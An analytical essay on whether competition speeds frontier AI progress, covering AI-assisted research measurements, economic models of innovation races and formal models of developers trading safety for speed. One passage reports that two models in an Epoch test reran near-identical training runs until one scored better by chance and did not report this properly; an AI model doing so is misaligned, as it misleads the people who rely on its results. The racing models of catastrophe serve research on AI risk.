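*METR Time Horizons*, which appeared early in 2026, predicts that the gain in speed will be temporary and that progress will return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027. When reinforcement learning used only a tiny part of a developer's computing power, the developer could increase it very quickly without buying many more chips. But if it used 1% of the total and its share grew tenfold each year, it would use all of the computing power after two years, and could then grow only as fast as the total.

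Progress had not slowed by the autumn of 2026. The best score on the index rose by 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra was still on the trend in September. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or something else was now driving progress.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, but this can't explain much of the change in 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer contributed was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. AI assistance is a much more plausible explanation for any acceleration since late 2025.

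The companies' own figures show large gains. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, trained the smallest, Luna, according to TMTPost's *GPT-5.6背后最恐怖的真相，AI已经开始自我进化了*.

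None of these figures directly measures how much faster research goes. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 100-hour project on coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The project then takes 50 + 50/8 ≈ 56 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used more elaborate economic models and assumed that the extra code was as good as the old. Kwa estimated that the speedup was more than twofold, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

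Staff surveys are of limited help. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR has found that such estimates are unreliable, and it criticised Anthropic for basing an earlier risk assessment partly on a staff survey.

METR then looked for better evidence at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work, interviews with about 15 employees, and internal data that included scores for unreleased models. METR found that progress on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

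If AI assistance accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is compatible with Anthropic's report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026).

These estimates are very imprecise. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

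Epoch's public table allows a partial check. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic began the second period 3 points behind OpenAI and ended it in first place, so part of its gain came from catching up. The best score from any developer rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025 and by 18.2 points a year from then until June 2026. That is 1.4 times as fast, the same as METR's figure for several companies. Even 1.4 is probably too high, because the leader in October 2025, GPT-5 Pro, was 2 points below the trend line, and a low starting point exaggerates later growth.

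Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public data understate the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Data from released models alone could support that conclusion. If so, the public frontier may accelerate later, as the internal models or their successors are released.

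A test by Epoch shows that models were far from replacing researchers, as opposed to helping them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

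Sol's method initially appeared to produce 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and neither reported this properly. People would have to check such work carefully, which would take up some of the time AI saves.

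The two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still fell short even though the human paper was probably in their training data, so implementing a known idea was evidently hard for them too.

These results are consistent with METR's. A model that can't invent a good training method can still write the code for a researcher who has one, and the researcher can then try more ideas in a week. Epoch's test suggests that people were still supplying most of the good ideas. If that remains true, the speed-up should eventually reach a limit, because writing code faster doesn't make people think of better experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which reports a different test of AI agents, expresses more doubt, citing shortages of computing power and the need to collect data from real-world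 experiments.

### How competition could work through these causes

Computing power, reasoning and AI assistance are ways to improve a model, and competition may be one reason developers pursued them so hard, so they are not really alternatives to competition as an explanation. A company that fears losing customers may buy more chips, put more researchers on a promising method, or give its staff the newest internal model as soon as it works.

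This makes the usual accounting misleading. Suppose a developer would double its computing power every year without close rivals, but quadruples it because of competition. A study that compares progress with computing power would attribute all of the gain to chips, even though competition caused one of each year's two doublings.

The most obvious link between competition and faster progress is money. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power. But the growth doesn't show that competition helps, since it may only reflect how useful the models have become. Competition also pushes prices down, as Todd notes, which leaves each company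 less to spend. Economists have long debated whether the pressure to innovate outweighs the lost profit, and the next section discusses this question.

Competition may also have sped up the spread of reasoning models. DeepSeek and Google had their own by January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first, and Anthropic followed in February. Their speed suggests that none of them wanted to be left behind. But the method may also have been easy to copy once OpenAI had proved that it worked, or several companies may already have been developing it.

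The effect of a shorter wait before release is easier to estimate. GPT-4 waited 218 days and Claude Fable 5 an estimated 114. If competition caused the whole difference, it brought the newer model forward by 104 days, which at 14 points a year is a one-time gain of about 4 points. The best public score rose by 36 points between those two models, so earlier releases can account for only a small part of the progress. If competition made AI advance much faster, it must have changed the research itself.

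Competition can also slow research. Anthropic said it cut METR's evidence to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company with no rivals would have less reason to keep such findings secret, and researchers elsewhere could build on them.

### What evidence would isolate competition

To measure the effect of competition, we would need to see how fast developers make progress when rivalry changes and little else does. Such cases are rare, but a few events come close.

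A sudden setback for one developer would help test whether competition drives the pace of progress, especially if the setback were unrelated to the state of AI research. In June 2026, a US export-control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to the public shortly after its launch. It was still unavailable on 26 June, when OpenAI gave selected partners access to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, though it could have slowed down if it had been hurrying mainly because of Fable 5.

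That tells us little, because OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.6 before Fable 5 came out, and it had no reason to expect a long absence. A proper test would use OpenAI's internal schedules. If the company postponed a planned release after the directive, the length of the delay would measure the effect of losing competitive pressure. Researchers would also have to compare OpenAI with a developer that doesn't compete with Anthropic, since the directive may have made every American company more cautious.

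Periods of weak rivalry are also informative. GPT-4's year in the lead seems to be one, and the frontier barely moved during it, but progress elsewhere was fast. Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scored 119.5, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 less than eight months later, a rate of 11 points a year, though both scores have wide margins of error. A more useful comparison would be how quickly OpenAI's internal models improved during that year and the next, but OpenAI has not published those scores.

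Finally, researchers could compare fields of AI. The makers of weather models, protein models and chatbots can all use the same chips and many of the same methods, but some of these fields have many more strong competitors than others. If competition speeds up progress, the crowded fields should have accelerated more. A fair comparison would be hard to make, because a field with a lot of money attracts both more competitors and more research.

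Researchers can make a similar comparison among a single model's abilities, but there the effects of competition and reinforcement learning are difficult to tell apart. Models have improved very fast at programming, which either explanation would predict, because it is the work that developers compete hardest to sell and it suits reinforcement learning, since a program can check the results. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare progress on valuable work that is hard to check, such as giving business advice, with progress on puzzles that are easy to check but that nobody would pay to have solved. Progress should have accelerated on the valuable work if competition matters most, and on the puzzles if reinforcement learning does.

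## When does competition speed up innovation, and when does it slow it down?

Economists have studied this question in other industries for decades. Competition tends to speed up innovation when rivals are closely matched and whoever succeeds keeps much of the reward. It tends to slow innovation when it pushes profits so low that success earns little, or when one firm gets so far ahead that the others give up. The leading AI developers are closely matched, which points towards faster progress. They also learn from each other quickly and compete on price, but how this affects progress is much less certain.

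### The patent race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, set out a simple model of a race to make a discovery. Several identical firms each invest a sum at the start. The more a firm invests, the better its chance of succeeding in each year, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize.

Let h be one firm's rate of success per year and H the sum of all the firms' rates. The average wait for the discovery is then 1/H years. If the prize is worth W on the day somebody wins it and the interest rate is r, a firm's expected profit is

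expected profit = W × h / (H + r) − the sum it paid.

Suppose the prize is worth $1 billion, the interest rate is 10%, and a success rate of h costs $12.5 billion × h². A rate of 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance each year, costs $125 million, and doubling the rate quadruples the cost. The results below assume that each firm chooses the most profitable rate given what its rivals are doing.

| Firms | Each firm spends | Total spending | Average wait | Spent by firms that lose |
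|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 million | $125 million | 10 years | none |
| 2 | $110 million | $220 million | 5.3 years | $110 million |
| 4 | $77 million | $307 million | 3.2 years | $230 million |

Each firm spends less as rivals join, because its chance of winning falls. But total spending rises and the discovery comes sooner. Loury proved that this holds under mild conditions.

Competition accounts for only part of the gain in speed. In this example, each extra dollar a firm spends achieves less than the last, so several small projects make faster progress than one big project with the same total budget. Splitting the single firm's $125 million among four separate laboratories would cut the average wait from 10 years to 5, even if they had no reason to compete. Competition then adds $182 million of spending and cuts the wait to 3.2 years.

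Loury also showed that racing firms spend more than is good for them as a group. A firm that spends more brings the discovery forward, but it also lowers its rivals' chance of winning, and it ignores their loss. If the four firms in the example planned together to maximise their combined profit, they would spend $113 million and wait 5.3 years. Racing costs them another $194 million and saves about two years. That may still be good for everyone else if the discovery is worth much more to society than to the winner.

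When firms pay also matters. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed the model so that firms keep paying until one of them wins. Each firm then spends more per year as rivals join, because a shorter race means fewer years of spending. If a lone firm in the example paid $33 million a year for its 10% rate, each of four competing firms would pay $58 million a year. AI developers buy chips in advance but pay for staff and electricity as they go, so either pattern is possible.

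Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* that more competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, while more competition between products already on sale lowers it. AI developers face both kinds. A laboratory may hurry to finish a better model because another is close, but when both cut prices on the models they already sell, they have less to gain from the next one.

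### Why a monopolist may hold back

A company that already dominates a market has less to gain from a better product than a newcomer does. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and a new product that makes the old one obsolete would earn $150 million. The monopolist would gain only $50 million a year by introducing it, while a newcomer would gain the full $150 million. Kenneth Arrow described this difference in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect (Gilbert, 2006, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*).

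Arrow assumed that nobody could threaten the monopolist. If a newcomer might get the new product first, the monopolist may have more reason to hurry than the newcomer. Suppose the new product is better than the old one but not good enough to drive it out. If the monopolist gets it first, it earns $120 million a year, but if the newcomer does, the two compete and earn $40 million each. The newcomer would pay up to $40 million a year for the product and the monopolist up to $80 million, because getting it would also keep a competitor out.

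This argument works best when the firm that spends the most is sure to win. Gilbert reports that Jennifer Reinganum instead assumed in 1983 that spending only improved a firm's chances. In her model, the monopolist again invested less than its challenger when the new product made the old one worthless.

The replacement effect is probably weak among today's leading AI developers. A developer that delays a new model to protect sales of its old one may lose those sales anyway, since the top model on Epoch AI's index has typically stayed first for only about seven weeks. OpenAI has repeatedly replaced its own leading models, which fits this reasoning. The effect would matter much more if one developer pulled far ahead or bought its main rivals.

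### Level rivals and distant ones

In several models of races with more than one step, firms try hardest when they are level. Suppose two firms each need five breakthroughs to win, and each breakthrough is equally likely to go to either firm. If both have four, the next breakthrough decides the race. If one has four and the other has one, the trailing firm has a 1 in 16 chance of winning, and another breakthrough would only raise it to 1 in 8. The trailing firm therefore has much less reason to spend heavily, and the leader has less reason to worry.

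*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models an innovation race in which firms choose how hard to work. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race. In the model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm that gets far enough ahead makes the others drop out, and can then slow down.

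People in a laboratory experiment behaved in roughly this way. Kassab and Xie (2025) randomly paired participants in a patent race and varied who started ahead. On average, tied players put in the most effort, leaders less, and followers the least.

But followers sometimes spend more to catch up. Gilbert describes a model by Ulrich Doraszelski in which past research keeps improving a firm's chance of success, so a leader can rely on what it already knows and spend less while the follower spends more. Whether followers spend more or less depends on how much accumulated experience adds to the chance of success, which nobody has measured well for AI.

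AI development also differs from these models because the race may have no end. A developer that falls behind this month can still earn money from a model that takes the lead next month. So it has less reason to give up than a firm in those models that needs four more breakthroughs when its rival needs one. The models apply more directly if developers believe that the first to build much stronger AI will win for good.

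### The inverted U

If competition encourages innovation in firms that are level with their rivals and discourages it in firms that are behind, innovation might rise with competition up to a point and then fall. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found this inverted-U pattern in data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, across 17 industries. They counted each industry's patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited, and measured competition by profit margins, with lower margins meaning more competition.

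Patenting was highest in industries where profits were about 5% of sales, after allowing for the cost of capital. That was close to the middle of the sample, so neither more competition nor less would have raised patenting much in a typical industry. Causation could run the other way, because a successful invention can raise a firm's margins. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition caused by policies that had little to do with invention, including privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and the curve barely changed. They found a similar curve for research spending, but had too little data for it to be statistically significant.

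Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model of an industry with two firms, which are either level or one step apart. When the firms are level, fiercer competition squeezes the profits of both, so each has more to gain by getting ahead. They call this the escape-competition effect. When one firm is behind, fiercer competition reduces what it can earn by drawing level, so it tries less hard to catch up. They call this the Schumpeterian effect, after Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that firms need the prospect of large profits to innovate.

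Competition also changes how often the firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to try to get ahead, so they stay level for long periods, and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is strong, one firm soon gets ahead and the other is slow to catch up. The industry then spends most of its time with a discouraged follower, and more competition slows innovation. For some values in the model, innovation only rises or only falls as competition increases.

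The British data also showed more innovation, and a steeper curve, in industries where firms had similar technology, which describes the top of the AI industry well. But the model assumes that whenever the leader makes a new advance, a follower automatically copies its previous one. A leader in the model can therefore never increase its advantage, so it does no research. AI leaders do a lot of research, so the model is a poor guide to the point at which competition would become harmful in AI.

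Profit margins don't help much in placing AI developers on the British curve either. OpenAI's operating losses would put it beyond the competitive end of the chart. A company with such losses in an ordinary industry might have no money left for research, but OpenAI can keep spending for as long as investors expect large profits later.

### Did AMD make Intel innovate faster?

Comparisons between industries can miss important details, so some economists study one industry closely. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) examines the processors in personal computers, where Intel and its smaller rival AMD made 95% of sales. The case resembles AI in some ways. Benchmarks measured processor performance directly, performance doubled about every seven quarters, and new products came out nearly every quarter.

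Goettler and Gordon modelled how Intel and AMD set prices and research budgets and how customers decided when to upgrade. They fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004, then simulated the industry without AMD. In the simulation, processors improved only 4.2% faster, even though Intel alone spent twice as much on research as the two firms had spent together. Prices were about 50% higher, and customers were $12 billion a year worse off.

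In Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel innovates faster without AMD because processors last. Most buyers in 2004 already had a computer, so Intel had to offer something much better to get them to replace it. Even a monopolist competes with the chips it sold three years earlier, and without AMD, Intel could charge more for each upgrade. When Goettler and Gordon replaced AMD with a firm as strong as Intel, innovation was about 16% slower than with AMD. Theories about evenly matched rivals would suggest the opposite, but in this model the two equal firms cut prices so much that research was less profitable.

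The result depends on the market. In other simulations, two firms innovated faster than one when new customers arrived quickly enough, or when customers cared a lot about quality and little about price. Nobody has observed Intel without AMD, so the 4.2% estimate also depends on how well the model describes the firms and their customers.

Demand for AI, judging by the leading companies' revenue, is growing much faster than demand for computers was. That makes AI more like the simulations in which competition sped up innovation. Customers also rent AI models instead of owning them. This may not strengthen the case for competition, even though a monopolist could keep collecting subscriptions for an old model. When Goettler and Gordon made simulated processors wear out faster, innovation fell by more with two firms than with one, because customers had less time to benefit from the better product.

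### The case for one big laboratory

Some people argue that AI would advance faster if fewer companies worked on it. Competing developers divide researchers and chips among similar projects, and each has to rediscover what the others keep secret. Competition also lowers the profits that could pay for larger projects. A single laboratory could assign all the researchers to the most promising idea and use all the chips for one training run.

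People who argue that market concentration helps innovation usually cite Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Its staff invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T's secure income allowed them to work for years on problems that would not soon lead to a product, and supporters of concentration doubt that several smaller telephone companies would have paid for the same research.

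Bell Labs shows that a monopolist can support excellent research, but not that competitors would have done less. We remember it because it succeeded, and we can't know what a divided industry would have invented. AT&T was also an unusual monopolist. Regulators controlled its prices, and a 1956 antitrust settlement made it license its existing patents, mostly without charge, so other companies could build on its inventions. A private AI monopoly would have no such duty unless a government imposed one.

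Broader evidence gives the argument only limited support. Gilbert found modest evidence that large firms gain more from better production methods, because they can apply the savings to more units. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly helps innovation and some evidence that competition does. AI developers work on both production methods and new products. A cheaper way to run a model is worth most to the company with the most users. A company with few users can attract more by releasing a more capable model.

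The effect of competition depends largely on whether research becomes more or less productive as a project grows. The patent-race example assumed that it becomes less productive, so four laboratories beat one with the same total budget. Loury's model also allows a range in which doubling a budget more than doubles the chance of success. If a training run needs a minimum number of chips to work at all, four laboratories with a quarter of the chips each may achieve nothing while one laboratory with all the chips succeeds.

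Loury also assumed that the firms' chances of success were independent. If four AI developers try nearly the same method, they are likely to succeed or fail together, and the extra attempts add less than in the example. Pooling their work would then sacrifice little variety. But a single laboratory may abandon a good idea because a few managers dislike it, and an outside team with its own money can prove them wrong.

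### Faster and worse

Competition can shorten a project by making people stop too early. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structure of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. Clancy notes in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that few fields let researchers measure both effort and quality so well.

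A scientist who spends longer on a protein structure gets a better result but risks losing credit to another team. Hill and Stein predicted that the most promising proteins would attract the most teams, and that those teams would hurry most. In the data, structures that looked more important beforehand did draw more competition, and they were finished faster and were of lower quality.

Important proteins might also be harder to study well, which would lower quality even without a race. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to try to publish first. The pattern was weaker in their work, so racing was probably a large part of the cause. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971.

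Judging competition by the date of the first result can overstate how much time it saves. If a team publishes six months early and others spend three months repairing the work, the field has gained three months at most, and researchers have done the work twice. An AI developer that cuts testing short could create the same problem, as customers find faults that another month's work would have removed. But a developer can correct a model after release and learn from how people use it, so an early release is not always a loss.

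### Close rivals, easy copying and a large prize

The leading AI developers are closely matched, which is the clearest reason to expect competition to speed them up. Most models predict that closely matched rivals will put in high effort, and the British data support this. The main reason for caution is the simulated contest between two equal Intels, which shows that price cuts can cancel the effect. Developers further behind, such as Meta, could in theory either try harder or give up.

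Copying could speed up innovation or slow it down. It reduces the reward for an advance, since others soon sell something similar, but it also keeps weaker rivals competing. Goettler and Gordon found both effects when they varied how much a lagging processor firm could learn from the leader. Without such learning, the follower eventually gave up and the leader put less effort into innovating, while with a great deal of it, neither firm gained much by being ahead. Innovation peaked between these extremes, at 11% above the rate for a monopolist.

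AI developers may be near that middle range, though nobody has measured this. Rivals have usually needed several months to match an advance, which is long enough for the inventor to earn something from it but not long enough to feel safe. Faster copying would probably weaken the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyses the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately and nobody can get ahead. But sharing also avoids duplicated work, so progress might not slow even if the race weakened.

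A larger prize tends to increase both speed and waste. If the prize in the patent-race example doubles to $2 billion, four firms spend $652 million instead of $307 million, and the average wait falls from 3.2 years to 2.2. The effect depends on the difference between winning and losing, which can be smaller than it looks. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams of biologists who lost a race to publish were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, although the winners got more attention.

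For AI, the size of the prize is the most uncertain of these conditions. If first place brings an extra $100 million a week, a seven-week lead is worth $700 million, while a lead as long as GPT-4's would be worth about $5 billion. Close competition shortens each lead, which reduces the ordinary commercial prize but not a prize that goes permanently to the first company to build much stronger AI.

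## How much faster do racing AI developers go in formal models?

In one model, racing developers go nearly four times as fast as they would under a speed limit that binds all of them. Gan assumes that three racing developers would get through the final stretch of AI development in 18 months, and estimates that it would take them 69 months under the limit. The 69-month estimate depends on how dangerous the work is and how quickly developers gain computing power. Other models better explain when developers would hold back, but they don't include estimates of how many months a race would save.

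In all of these models, unlike in models of ordinary patent races, the winner may cause a catastrophe that also ruins the losers.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

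A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The extra risk of disaster matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

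s = μ / (e × n),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to matter.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
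| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous because teams can better see when they would gain by cutting safety. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking more risk, and a leader that sees a close rival will cut safety to stay ahead. Less enmity makes the race much safer. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

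This model shows who finishes first but not when, so we can't use it to work out how much time a race saves.

### Computing power, capability and danger

Gan's model does include time. It runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer going at what Gan calls full speed uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for research to make models more capable, and 5% for research to make them safer.

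Computing power doubles every six months, but it has diminishing returns, so a developer that uses four times as much for capability research only doubles its pace. Research also becomes ten times as productive between the start and the finish because better models help with it. Progress therefore speeds up, and a developer at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway but only three more to finish.

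The danger comes from having a capable model in use, which carries some risk every month, and from training a stronger one, which carries a risk for each step forward. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%.

A developer that goes slower therefore spends more months exposed to the models it already has, but knows more about safety by the time it builds the next one. In Gan's main case, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when a little more knowledge would help most.

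### How long the final stretch takes

Let x be the share of computing power that a developer uses for capability research, and T(x) the number of months it needs. Gan's formula is

e^(γT(x)) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1),

where x₀ is the full-speed share of 50% and T₀ is 18 months. The exponent ε is ½ and represents the diminishing returns. The growth rate γ is such that research capacity doubles every 12 months. With these numbers, and x as a percentage, the formula becomes

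2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.828 × √(50/x).

If a developer cuts its research share from 50% to 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.828 × 1.414 = 3.586, and the developer needs 12 × log₂(3.586) = 22.1 months, only about four more than before. The delay is small because, with diminishing returns, half the computing power still gives 71% of the pace, and because the slower developer does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

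Slowing down a lot therefore requires an enormous cut. We can use the formula to find the share, x, that would make the work last 69 months. Since 2^(69/12) is 53.8, √(50/x) must be 52.8/1.828, or 28.9, so x is 50/28.9², or about 0.06%. That matches the share Gan reports for the common rule.

Using only 0.06% of its computing power nearly halts a developer at first, but not later, because that power doubles every six months. After 69 months, the developer has about 2,900 times as much computing power as it started with, and 0.06% of that is 1.7 times its entire starting amount. A racing developer, by comparison, starts by using half of its computing power.

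The 69-month figure therefore depends on nearly six years of rapid growth in computing power. That growth is close to the historical rate, but Gan assumes it would continue even if models improved very slowly for years, and investors might not pay for that. If computing power didn't grow at all and full speed still took 18 months, the work would take about 43 years at a share of 0.06%. Developers would presumably agree on a higher share in that case.

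Gan also considers a common rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months. Under this rule, developers use 7.7% of their computing power for research and finish in 30 months. The chance of catastrophe is 47%, compared with 6% under the rule without this limit.

### How the contest and the shared danger make developers hurry

Developers in the model hurry partly to take a prize before a rival does and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. At the finish, one winner takes half of the industry's value as a prize, and the surviving developers share the rest equally. Arriving early helps a developer win but doesn't guarantee it. A developer with a year's head start is 2.5 times as likely to win as a rival, so against two rivals who are level with each other, it wins 55% of the time.

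Suppose three developers are level and one of them considers waiting another month. Waiting would reduce its expected payoff by 2.75%, with 0.25% lost because the money comes later and 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize. Its delay would also make everyone safer, but only by a third as much as if all three waited. So it will wait only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by at least about 8.25% (3 × 2.75%) in relative terms, for instance from 25% to 27%.

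If all developers follow a common rule, none falls behind by waiting, and every developer's delay counts toward survival. Waiting another month is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by just 0.25%.

Gan removes these incentives one at a time. In the table below, the 37-month figure comes from applying the arrival formula to Gan's research share, and the other figures are Gan's.

| Why developers hurry | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
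|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared danger | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Shared danger only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of what a common rule would achieve. But if Gan first makes each developer count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the two incentives multiply. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same chance at the prize.

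The order of removal matters less for time, which is the better measure of how much racing speeds up AI. Removing the contest first adds 37 of the 51 extra months, and removing it second adds 32. Either way, the contest accounts for roughly two thirds of the difference in speed.

### More developers, open publication and one developer's restraint

Adding a second developer accounts for most of the extra speed. A single developer has no rival to beat and bears all the danger itself, so under Gan's formula it takes 69 months, the same as under a common rule. Two developers take 27.7 months and three take 18. With four or five, each uses the maximum 95% for research, leaving nothing for customers, and they finish in 14.6 months.

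These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't add danger in itself, so at a given speed, three developers together are as dangerous as two. If each new developer does add danger, developers may put less into research as more of them join, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Unlike adding rivals, publishing every finding immediately would slow developers down. Gan finds that they would move at the same pace as under a common rule. The contest would end because nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, and the developer would itself face the danger that research created. Publication would work less well in practice, because developers publish late and keep some research private, and because foreign rivals can read what they publish.

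A single developer that slows down delays the technology much less. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By the arrival formula, they would finish in about 20 months instead of 18.

The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a common rule achieves. Most of this drop comes from having one fewer developer creating danger, since the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had kept using 50%.

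How rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly the size at which they don't respond. If it were any smaller, they would speed up.

Developers also speed up when their work becomes safer. Learning 25% more from safety research each month would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if they kept the same speed. But racing developers would increase capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

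### How much of the result is assumed

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation. Both figures are one group's judgement about the future, and Gan calls them illustrative.

Changing either number changes the answer a lot. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the best common rule allows 0.72% of computing power for research. The work would then take about 48 months by the arrival formula, so racing would be 2.7 times as fast instead of 3.8.

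The length of the final stretch matters even more. If the strength of the contest stays the same but the final stretch would take nine months at full speed, racing developers use more than the full-speed share and finish in seven months, nine times as fast as under a common rule. If it would take 36 months at full speed, they finish in 39, only about twice as fast as under a common rule.

Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would pick the 50% share. At that share, a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of survival by 8.25%. The delay in receiving money and the shared danger can explain why developers pass up gains of up to 0.75%. Gan attributes the other 7.5 points to the contest, so the contest's role is large partly because it includes whatever the other two factors don't explain.

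That residual includes anything else that makes developers hurry. They may want to cure diseases sooner, fear a foreign government or need revenue to pay their debts. They may also think the risk is much lower than 75%, which could account for the whole residual. If developers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, they would use more than half of their computing power for research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these are not estimates of the risk at full speed.

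Gan's value for the contest's strength means that a seven-week lead, typical on Epoch AI's index, multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize by about 1.13. Halving that strength would lengthen the race to about 29 months, and doubling it would shorten the race to 14.6 months, so an independent estimate would help. Researchers could compare the 1.13 figure with how many customers developers gain and keep after taking the lead.

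A more basic limitation is that danger is the only reason to slow down in this model. Capability research leaves developers serving fewer customers, but the income they lose isn't counted in the model. Without danger, racing developers and those under a common rule would all use the maximum 95% and finish in 14.6 months. The model can therefore show how far competition can stop developers from slowing down when they would all be better off doing so, but not whether competition speeds up ordinary progress by attracting money or making people work harder.

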